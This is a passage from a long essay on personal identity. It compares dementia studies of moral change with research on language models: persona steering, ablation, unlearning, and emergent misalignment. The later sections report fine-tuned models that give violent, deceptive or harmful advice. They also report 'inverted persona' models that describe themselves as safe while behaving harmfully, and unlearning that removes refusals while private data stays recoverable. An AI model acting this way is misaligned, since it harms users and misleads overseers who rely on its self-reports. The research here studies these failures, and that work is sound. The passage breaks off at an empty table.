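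Later philosophers, including Derek Parfit, answered Reid by replacing direct memory with a chain of psychological connections. The main connections listed in *Do You Remember Who You Are?* (Gligorov and Langston, 2021) are remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping a belief, desire, ideal or character trait. Two stages of a life are psychologically continuous if overlapping connections link them, even if few connections join them directly. The general is therefore continuous with the boy through the officer.

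Ruth passes this test too. Her disease changes her only a little from one day to the next, and her memories connect her with the distant past. Phineas Gage's injury was sudden, but he still knew his family and his own history. However, connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thought it mattered more than strict identity. Ruth at 65 shares many memories with Ruth at 50 but few values. Parfit's view can therefore explain why her family might grieve for her without implying that she no longer exists.

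It doesn't settle how much a lost value should count against a surviving memory. Psychologists have tried to find out how other people weigh the two.

### Experiments with imagined losses

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. In some versions he also loses one mental faculty. Participants rated the statement that he is "still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree):

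| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognize objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience took the average past the neutral point of 4. Some participants thought memory mattered because of its effect on character. One wrote that a man who had forgotten everything he was taught would have a different personality and so be a different person.

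In another experiment, 209 people rated from 0 to 100 percent how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61 percent and memories 39, but individual items varied widely. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 22, while losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69 and losing empathy scored 64, and people with the right temporal variant of frontotemporal dementia can lose both.

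Participants also judged moral traits most important to identity when they imagined a soul moving to a new body, a reincarnation, and a meeting with a friend after 40 years. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication of the 2014 work and extends it to compare morality with ideology and religion. The result therefore seems reliable for judgments about imagined people, but these may differ from the judgments of people who have lived with the effects of a real brain injury.

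### What relatives said about real patients

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) turned to people who had. They posted notices in online support groups, and 248 people, mostly spouses or partners, completed a survey. They described 76 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 114 with Alzheimer's disease and 58 with ALS, which served as a comparison because it mainly affects movement. On average, symptoms had begun eight years earlier. Four questions measured how far the patient's identity seemed to have changed:

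| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = not at all, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

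Identity seemed to change most in frontotemporal dementia and least in ALS. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much the illness interfered with daily life, so differences in disability probably don't explain the pattern.

The researchers asked participants how much each patient had changed on 64 traits. They compared the 15 traits most related to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with the 15 least related, such as creativity, humor and energy. Participants also rated symptoms such as amnesia, depression and aphasia (trouble with language). The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each change was linked to perceived identity change when the others were held constant.

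Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, so if two patients were otherwise alike but one had changed morally by one standard deviation more, the model predicted 0.73 standard deviations more identity change in that patient. The coefficient for aphasia was 0.15. Amnesia (−0.03), non-moral personality change, depression, movement problems and length of illness had no measurable effect. Together the predictors accounted for 65 percent of the variation in identity change.

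Moral change was also the only significant predictor among patients with frontotemporal dementia alone, with a coefficient of 0.80. In that analysis, "moral" change meant antisocial behavior, apathy, reduced empathy and lost inhibitions. Apathy is an odd inclusion, since someone can lose interest in their surroundings without becoming less honest.

*Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced*, a study of people caring for a husband or wife with dementia, found no correlation between the memory problems of the person with dementia and how far their spouse felt that the relationship had continued.

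### Problems with the survey

Relatives who join online support groups may be more distressed than others, or more used to describing the patient as lost. They also reported the diagnoses themselves, and the analysis combined all forms of frontotemporal dementia. These problems make the averages uncertain, but they don't obviously explain why moral change mattered so much more than amnesia.

A more serious weakness is that each patient had only one reporter, who rated the patient's morals and identity in one sitting. A wife who feels she is living with a stranger may rate her husband as less loyal and generous because of that feeling, which would inflate the 0.73. A second relative's ratings of the patient's morals would have provided a check.

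The survey also measured memory less thoroughly than morality. The main model used 15 ratings for moral change but only one for amnesia, and a single rough rating tends to make a real effect look smaller. For Alzheimer's disease, the researchers could combine five kinds of memory loss into one measure, which had a coefficient of 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The memory result was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but 114 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The survey is good evidence that moral change matters a great deal to relatives, but much weaker evidence that memory loss doesn't.

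Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia also gave fairly moderate answers. Their average rating for "the same person underneath" was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, and their average for still knowing the patient was higher. Few of them could have meant that the patient had ceased to exist.

### Changes for better and for worse

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that many such experiments confuse identity with similarity. DRZE's *Numerical identity* points out that numerical identity has no degrees. This supports their argument, because the questions use a scale from "superficial" to "fundamental", which must therefore measure something else.

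The main reply to Starmans and Bloom draws on an experiment in Tobia's *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015). Tobia had 140 people read a fictional version of Gage's accident. Half read about a kind man who enjoyed helping people and became a cruel man who enjoyed harming them. The other half read about a cruel man who became kind. Participants then rated their agreement on a scale from 1 (Art, who thinks he is the same man but has changed) to 7 (Bart, who thinks the original man has died and a different person exists). The average was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind.

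The two changes are equally large, so similarity alone should not produce this difference. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, explain it by a common belief that everyone has a good "true self." On this view, a cruel man who becomes kind seems to have revealed his true self, while a kind man who becomes cruel seems to have lost it. De Freitas and colleagues think relatives who say a patient is no longer there mean it almost literally.

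In *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people believe in a good true self, but deny that a person who loses it ceases to exist. They compare the remark that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" to "I'm just not myself today," which nobody means literally. Kindness can be the most important thing about a person even if that person would still exist without it.

Tobia's averages support Starmans and Bloom's view, because people leaned toward thinking that Phineas was the same man with a changed character, even when he became cruel. Both averages were on that side of the midpoint.

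A larger study by Lee and Feldman in 2025 confirmed that people see moral improvement as closer to the true self than moral decline, according to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications. The effect was about half as large as in the original study, and it may also depend on the question asked. In the pill experiment, removing psychopathy scored 74 percent, ten points more than removing empathy, although losing psychopathy is presumably an improvement.

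The survey of relatives cannot separate the effects of moral change from those of moral decline, because these diseases mostly make people worse. A better test would include patients like the stern woman who became happier and more talkative after her tumor operation. If the direction of change matters, her husband should be less inclined to call her a stranger than the husband of a warm woman who became cold. Direction can't be the only factor, though, since memory loss is also a change for the worse.

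### Counting the people in the story

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Tobia's experiment and then, to test what participants meant, asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. Participants again agreed more with Bart, who says Phineas is no longer the same person, when Phineas became cruel (3.32) than when he became kind (2.65). But 92 percent counted only one person when he became cruel, and 93 percent did when he became kind.

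They got a similar result with Jim. Readers were less sure that he was "still Jim" if he had lost his memories or his conscience, although the difference between those two losses was not statistically significant this time. Yet 91 percent counted one person after the loss of memory and 93 percent after the loss of conscience. When Jim's mind had not changed at all, the figure was 86 percent. (These percentages leave out the few participants who counted three or more people.)

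Some readers may have counted people just by counting bodies. But participants in the Phineas experiment also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character, which would be false if the accident had created a new person.

Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two kinds of sameness. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes a study in which Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used these phrases to make clear which kind they meant. With the clearer wording, participants were more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. Ambiguous wording may therefore have exaggerated the importance of memory as well as morality.

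Everett and colleagues defend the earlier research by asking about duties. They reason that people owe special duties to their mother because of who she is, so those duties should weaken only if she seems to be someone else. They asked 290 participants to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that only one patient could be saved. When both patients had lost their conscience, 23 percent chose to save neither, compared with 5 percent when both had lost their memories.

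This is weak evidence about identity. People might refuse to save someone without a conscience because they think he is dangerous, and the duties of friendship can end when a friend becomes cruel, even if he is still the same person. A second experiment, about caring for one of the patients at home, found no significant difference in identity ratings even between patients who had lost their conscience and patients whose minds had not changed.

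Someone who says a patient is "not the same person" may not be exaggerating, even if they accept that the patient is still the same individual. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe suggests that personal identity may work like the concept of a scientist. Someone who doesn't care about evidence can be a scientist by profession but not a "true" scientist. Similarly, Ruth could be the same individual and yet, in a sense that matters deeply to her family, no longer be Ruth.

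Relatives often seem to see the patient as both a different person and the same one. In *Navigating dementia care*, an interview study in Lima, family members said that the patient had become "a different person." One man recalled apologizing to a woman his wife had confronted: "My wife. She's sick."

### What these judgments can prove

Even if every relative believed the original person had died, they could all be wrong. Their judgments are evidence of what they value in a person and how they use the word "same," but a theory of identity also has to be consistent.

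According to Tobia, if whether a change is for the better or worse has nothing to do with identity, then people's intuitions about Gage are poor evidence, because they respond to that difference. If it does matter, then whether someone still exists depends partly on whether they have become better or worse. This is hard to accept, because two neighbors who disagreed about politics could watch a man change parties and reach different conclusions about whether he still existed, without either being wrong about the facts.

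Ruth is probably still numerically the same person. Locke's memory criterion and Parfit's account of psychological continuity both support this, as does Reid's view that identity doesn't depend on psychological traits. But she has lost much of what her family loved in her, and that is a real loss even if she is the same person.

### Whose earlier wishes should count

Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he commits to the plan in a document that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, because the man who asks will be only his "corrupted later self." In middle age he does ask her, and Parfit thought she might plausibly feel bound by her promise to the young man.

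Doctors face a similar problem with advance directives, in which people set out what medical care they want if they become unable to decide. Gligorov and Langston suggest that a directive should apply if the patient is still similar enough to the person who wrote it. They think patients with Alzheimer's disease are more likely to meet this condition than patients with bvFTD. In one study they describe, people with advanced Alzheimer's disease described themselves consistently two weeks apart, although they underestimated their age by about 14 years. People with bvFTD may give up moral beliefs that most people share. Gligorov and Langston say that the directive might then no longer apply, and that doctors should decide based on the patient's quality of life.

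Gligorov and Langston define a self-concept by what the patient considers most important, but their evidence about bvFTD comes mainly from other people's judgments, which makes the comparison with Alzheimer's disease less clear. Many patients with bvFTD still describe themselves as they were before the disease, and many still say that stealing is wrong. In their stated beliefs, they may be more like their earlier selves than their conduct suggests.

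The proposal also has the awkward result that a directive could lapse in the middle of dementia and come back into force later. Gligorov and Langston would apply the directive at the very end, when little mental life is left, because the patient is still the same living organism. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* includes a broader objection, that if directives don't apply to people who are "no longer themselves," they never apply, since people write them for just that situation.

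If Ruth is one person throughout, her family has to decide which of her own wishes has more authority, rather than choose between two people's wishes. Her earlier wishes should carry great weight in large, lasting decisions about medical treatment or money, because she formed them when she could still weigh what was at stake. Parfit's nobleman is different because he changed his mind through ordinary aging and can presumably still reason about his land. Gligorov and Langston note that patients need decision-making capacity to revoke a directive, so the law can often settle the matter without a theory of identity.

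Ruth's present wishes still count, because she is the one who will be comfortable or miserable today. Gligorov and Langston discuss a rabbi with bvFTD who wants to eat shellfish. They would let him eat dessert, even if he never used to like it, but they are wary of the shellfish because it could damage his ties to his family and congregation. They accept that restrictions can lower a patient's quality of life. If denying him shellfish upset him every day, and his family could accept his eating it, the case for denying it would be much weaker. *Anticipatory Grief in Dementia* warns that relatives can cause friction by expecting a person to keep parts of an identity that the illness has changed.

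Relatives' approval of a new wish is a poor guide to whether it is authentic. Tobia also tested the nobleman's story and a reversed version in which a young man opposed to socialism later wants to give the land away. People were more likely to say that the older man was the same person, and free to release his wife from her promise, when he had become more generous. A family might make the same mistake with the lifelong conservative who became an animal rights activist. If he wanted to leave his house to an animal charity, relatives who supported the cause might call the wish authentic, while the others blamed the disease. A doctor assessing him should ask whether he understands what he is giving up and who will go without it, and should ask the same questions if he wants to leave the house to his children.

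## Whether character and knowledge come apart in language models

Researchers can do something close to giving a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, a trait and then removing it, which doctors cannot do with a patient. Several teams have done this using methods and terms from neuropsychology. Their results bear on whether dispositions can change while general knowledge stays intact, although most come from small models, and language models resemble patients only loosely.

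### How a model gets a character

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes each list step by step. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine what each layer does. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from a particular text using those weights. A model's general knowledge is therefore in its weights, while its activations reflect what it is currently reading or writing.

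During pretraining, a language model learns grammar, facts and the ways different people write by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) until it answers like a helpful assistant. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. Calling a model's dispositions a character does not imply that it feels anything.

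To show a double dissociation, researchers would have to change a model's character without changing its scores on knowledge tests, and remove some of its knowledge without changing its character. They have put much more effort into the first.

### Adding and removing a trait

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait and can raise or lower it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out the recipe:

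1. Write five instructions that call for the trait, such as being evil, and five that call for its absence.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 answers.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the answers with the trait, then over the answers without it.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector, v.

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations, h, as it writes, giving h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (4, 1) for evil answers and (1, 3) for harmless ones. Then v would be the difference between those averages, (3, −2). With α = 0.5, activations of (2, 2) would become (3.5, 1). Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

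Izawa and colleagues tried this with six traits, including evil, humor and sycophancy (excessive agreement), in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Steering raised and lowered the traits as intended. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5 percent, except when the trait was hallucination, the tendency to make things up. That exception is unsurprising, because this tendency partly concerns knowledge.

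MMLU scores also held when the steering was so strong that the model's writing no longer made sense, which weakens the case for treating this as the first half of a double dissociation. A model can apparently pick the right option from a list when it can't write a sensible paragraph. As with EVR, good test scores can hide serious problems. *PERSONA* (2026) also reports that steering preserved MMLU scores, but its method chooses how strongly to steer on each question and applied almost no steering on MMLU, so the result provides little evidence about how a changed character affects knowledge.

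The stronger evidence comes from disabling parts of a model. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another, contributed heavily to every trait they tested. They told the 7-billion-weight model to adopt a trait, then set the output of these heads and others like them to zero. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same. Zeroing random heads did not lower the trait scores. In these models, some parts evidently matter much more for expressing a character than for answering factual questions.

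Harmful traits were harder to separate from knowledge. Strengthening them by steering only the three heads sometimes impaired knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the whole layer did. The researchers infer that harmful answers rely on circuits that partly overlap with those used for factual reasoning.

Other methods have larger side effects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different Chen), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, boosted or suppressed individual units to produce high and low versions of the "Big Five" traits in four models. All ten versions followed instructions better, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average. But all ten did worse on hard reasoning problems, and the low-extraversion version scored 39.5 points lower. If extraversion itself helped a model reason, the high-extraversion version should have improved. It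 also did worse, so the intervention probably did some of the damage regardless of the trait.

Not every trait responds to steering, either. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models. They could strengthen 28 in one model and 18 in the other. Most of the rest, including empathy toward a patient and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, were already so strong that steering added little. One model refused to write the evil examples needed to compute an evil vector. A vector taken from a fine-tuned copy of that model still worked, so the original model had the direction even though the usual method could not be used to find it.

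### Emergent misalignment

Training can change a model's character in ways nobody chose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Beckmann and Butlin recount that the model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent or deceptive advice in answer to questions unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the wider change disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course.

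One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared activations before and after such training and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the harmful behavior most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's normal behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small group of persona directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that hadn't received the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

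Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where these features come from. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same material did. A model seems to learn how to imitate villains from stories about them, and to start behaving like one when it is trained to answer questions that way.

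These experiments mainly measured conduct. For what happens to knowledge, the most useful figures come from Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination, then counted how often the models carried out harmful requests. They also tried "preventative" steering, which adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning so that training has less reason to build the trait into the weights, and removes the vector afterwards. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmful requests carried out:

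| Model | Sycophancy examples | Hallucination examples | Hallucination examples, strongest steering | MMLU score, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 8 | 61 | 22 | 58.0–62.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 20 | 72 | 4 | 69.6–70.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 48 | 91 | 6 | 74.7–76.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out 20 percent of harmful requests after one kind of training and 72 percent after the other, but the two versions could have differed by at most 0.7 points in knowledge. This is good evidence for the first half of the dissociation, though each figure comes from a single run and the model was not trained on the insecure code used in the original experiment.

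Preventative steering had the side effect of cutting the rate of harmful compliance in that model to 4 percent, but the model's score for hallucination, the trait the steering was meant to prevent, was still 77 percent. Tang and colleagues conclude that stable knowledge scores do not show that a model is as safe as before. Similarly, a patient with bvFTD may still name objects correctly after their character has changed.

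### Removing knowledge

To show the other half of the dissociation, researchers would have to delete knowledge and find the model's character unchanged. They might delete the knowledge through unlearning or knowledge editing. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. Unlearning aims to remove information, such as private facts or instructions for making weapons, without necessarily putting anything in its place, while knowledge editing replaces a particular fact with another.

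The first difficulty is that knowledge often survives attempts to remove it. *Behemoth* (2026) mentions a model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. A later audit found that inventive questioning could still draw out much of what the model had known about the books. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) used editing methods to remove information and found that most combinations of method and target did not produce enough forgetting. More effective forgetting also tended to reduce overall performance. A model that retains knowledge it was trained to forget resembles a patient who has trouble retrieving memories more than one who never stored them.

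This research mostly measures how well a model forgets and how well it performs otherwise, not its character. A model that has lost its knowledge of poisons can't help a poisoner, but it may be as willing to as before. To find out, researchers would have to ask it for help with another crime that it still knows about, and compare its honesty, warmth and other traits before and after the knowledge is removed.

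*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) deals with one case where conduct does change. If a model has memorized private details about a woman and its developers then train it to refuse questions about her, deleting the details can also delete the refusal. That would be harmless if the details were gone, but unlearning sometimes only suppresses them, so the model could stop refusing while the details are still recoverable.

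The lost refusal concerned particular people, so it doesn't show that forgetting changes a model's character in general. Losing it is more like losing loyalty to particular friends in the right temporal variant of frontotemporal dementia. The claim that a model's character survives the loss of knowledge is plausible but largely untested.

### Where character and knowledge overlap

A language model learns about character and about the world from the same text, starting early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of the model OLMo-3. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, though humor took much longer to develop than evil. The vectors may exist sooner, because the method works only once a model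 can write coherently.

Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final version, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Later training changed how strongly each trait showed without erasing its direction. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, similarly concluded from 14 models that moral concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty took shape in pretraining and that later training selectively rearranged them.

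Traits and knowledge could be separable in a language model even if both start forming early in training. Children learn manners and vocabulary in the same years, but brain damage can affect one more than the other. However, a model's evil character seems to consist partly of its knowledge of how evil characters talk and act. If so, removing all that knowledge would remove the character too.

More direct evidence of overlap comes from studies of what models represent as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked in Gemma 3, a Google model, for a direction that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then had the model process a scripted conversation in which an AI came to say that it was conscious. Answers about consciousness that had registered as true now registered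 as false, and vice versa. Answers to basic science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly where they were along that direction.

The direction might have tracked the answer expected of the model, whether or not it was true. To guard against this, the researchers included examples in which they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. The reversal still happened. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also found that taking on a persona with a historical worldview only partly shifts a model's representation of truth. A new role therefore seems to affect the claims that matter to the role and leave most general knowledge unchanged.

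Preferences can shift further with a change of persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, then trained a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's activations, to predict its choices. For the ordinary assistant, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told the model to be evil, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A similar probe that used a different model to process only the text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't fully explain it.

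The probe was trained only on the assistant's choices, but it also helped predict the choices of six other characters. The assistant and these characters evidently share some, but not all, of the mechanisms behind their preferences. Adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The same direction separated true statements from false ones fairly well, so a model's activations do not fully separate what it favors from what it treats as true.

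I think most readers would conclude from these results that character and knowledge are partly separate in language models. Changing a model's character can leave its general knowledge nearly untouched, but it can also change how the model represents the facts and choices that its new role concerns.

### What ablation can show

Zeroing part of a model, as Izawa and colleagues did, is called ablation, and some researchers call the result a lesion. Two 2026 studies used ablation to imitate aphasia. They tested language instead of character but show how much researchers can conclude from a lesion in a model.

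Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about 1 billion weights and scored 112,426 of their answers for symptoms such as repetition, broken grammar and vague meaning. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of answers after damage to attention, and in 59.4 percent after damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. The kinds of symptom differed more than the totals. Feed-forward damage led to more vague and off-topic answers, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and the form of words. Neither mix of symptoms looked much like that of people with aphasia.

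The team found no symptoms when it removed a single layer from a model with 7 billion weights, but it did find them when it damaged several layers at once. The remaining layers may have compensated for the missing one, much as one anterior temporal lobe seems to compensate when surgeons remove the other. So a part may have a function even if removing it changes nothing.

A positive result is also hard to interpret. Roll and colleagues treat each lesion as a stress test, because it puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. The model may do a task badly after a lesion even if the removed part did not perform that task.

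*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to induce specific types of aphasia in language models by removing attention heads. The method removed heads until a classifier rated a model's story more likely than not to show the chosen type, then restored any heads that made no difference. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and aphasia type. The other four resulted in "scrambles," such as loops and stray brackets, that no patient would produce. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped heavily.

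Searching in this way shows that removing some combination of heads can produce the symptom. It is weaker evidence of how the intact model is organized, because the researchers kept searching until they found heads whose removal had that effect, whereas the site of a stroke isn't chosen to match a symptom. The random heads in the study by Izawa and colleagues helped guard against this kind of error.

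Researchers also use the term "double dissociation" for evidence weaker than a pair of lesions. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, applies it to two directions in a model's activations. One tracks whether a moral question mentions a rule or an outcome, and the other tracks whether the act is acceptable. The two were almost uncorrelated in three models. But on 32 newly worded questions, a probe for the first classified 19 correctly, while a keyword search classified 24 correctly. The direction may reflect wording more than moral reasoning, and Shi claims only that models are sensitive to how a question is framed.

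### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

The knowledge in a model's weights is its closest counterpart to semantic memory. The model has no close counterpart to episodic memory. It can draw on earlier parts of a conversation, but unless developers add a way to store notes, it starts the next conversation with no trace of the last. In that respect, an ordinary assistant is more like Henry Molaison than like someone with bvFTD. The experiments can therefore test whether character can change independently of general knowledge, but not whether it survives the loss of a remembered past, because the model never had one.

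Unlike brain damage, which takes something away, steering usually adds something. A misaligned model seems to switch to another character it had already learned to imitate, whereas people with bvFTD more often lose warmth and motivation without becoming someone else. The change in a model is also easy to undo by removing the vector or training on a few hundred good examples, but no comparable treatment restores a patient whose frontal lobes have shrunk.

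The leading explanations of character change in patients involve emotions and bodily responses, such as the loss of the sweat response before a risky choice. A model has no body, and a direction in its activations that predicts its choices isn't evidence that it feels anything about them. Similar behavior could therefore have different causes in patients and models, for example if a patient steals because theft no longer troubles him and a model recommends theft because a villain in a story would.

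A model's character may also be less stable than a person's, even before researchers alter it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, identified the units linked to each Big Five trait across 30 topics of conversation. For a single trait, the patterns of units for two topics could differ as much as those for two different traits. People also behave differently at work and at home, but a relative who rates a patient has usually seen both, whereas most persona studies rely on a few dozen questions and another model's scores.

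Models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because researchers can ask a model the same questions before and after a change and don't have to rely on anyone's memory of what it used to be like. But they have mostly done this with models of 1 to 30 billion weights, and the results depend on size. Chen and colleagues found that the effects of personality on reasoning had almost vanished in a model with 14 billion weights, and Izawa and colleagues found that the heads behind a trait were spread over more layers in larger models. The leading commercial models may separate character from knowledge either more or less cleanly than these small ones.

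## Whether language models with changed character describe themselves correctly

People with bvFTD often describe themselves as they were before the illness. Researchers can look for something similar in a language model by fine-tuning it until its behavior changes, then asking it to describe itself. So far, the answers have depended on the training data and on how researchers ask.

### Six versions of one model

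Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights, each on one kind of bad example: insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, bad legal advice, or bad security advice. All six developed emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow training on narrow bad examples.

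The researchers measured conduct by asking each version 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice and collecting ten answers to each. Another model scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). A question counted as harmful if any of its ten answers scored above 3. Each version also rated itself from 0 (aligned, meaning safe and in keeping with human values) to 1 (misaligned). In another 150 trials, it read descriptions of a cautious AI and a harmful AI and chose the one it resembled more.

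| Training data | Chose the harmful AI's description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the financial, sports and medical versions "coherent personas" because their self-descriptions match their conduct. They call the code, security and legal versions "inverted personas."

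The original Qwen rated itself 0.04, and the inverted versions rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41. Their ratings would have stayed near 0.04 if they had kept the original's self-description. Still, the shift is too small to call the self-ratings "inverted". A choice between two descriptions cannot detect a partial shift, because a model that has moved from 0.04 to 0.4 is still closer to the aligned end.

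Counting the worst of ten answers also makes a model look more harmful than it usually is. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of being harmful, 65 percent of questions (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would get at least one harmful answer in ten tries. The code version might therefore behave well nine times in ten, and the aligned description it chose might be accurate. This defense is weaker for the security version because, by the same arithmetic, at least 30 percent of its answers must have been harmful. That makes it hardly safer than the versions that described themselves as misaligned.

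The descriptions may also have fitted some versions badly. One described a harmful AI that considered gender equality unnecessary. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. A model that gives dangerous legal advice but doesn't oppose gender equality could reasonably reject that description. Weckauff and colleagues based the descriptions on behavior seen in their harmfulness test, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

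In a further test, each version saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The financial version chose 99 percent of its own highly harmful answers. The code version chose only 14 percent of its highly harmful answers but 97 percent of its harmless ones. Because harmful answers were always paired with harmless ones, the code version could have got these scores by usually picking the harmless answer, without recognizing its own writing. The result therefore largely repeats that of the choice between two AIs.

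The split between the two groups also appeared in Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights. The financial, sports and medical versions chose the harmful description 76 to 95 percent of the time, while the others chose the aligned one 86 to 99 percent of the time. Nobody yet knows what in the training data causes the difference.

### When self-ratings follow conduct

Two months earlier, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. The models' average self-ratings of misalignment across six traits, such as honesty and harmfulness, rose from 0.04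 to 0.53 after the first training and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 models, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers.

The averages for each kind of training are less tidy. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the self-rating here is the models' assessment of their own harmfulness:

| Training data | Measure | After bad training | After good training |
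|---|---|---|---|
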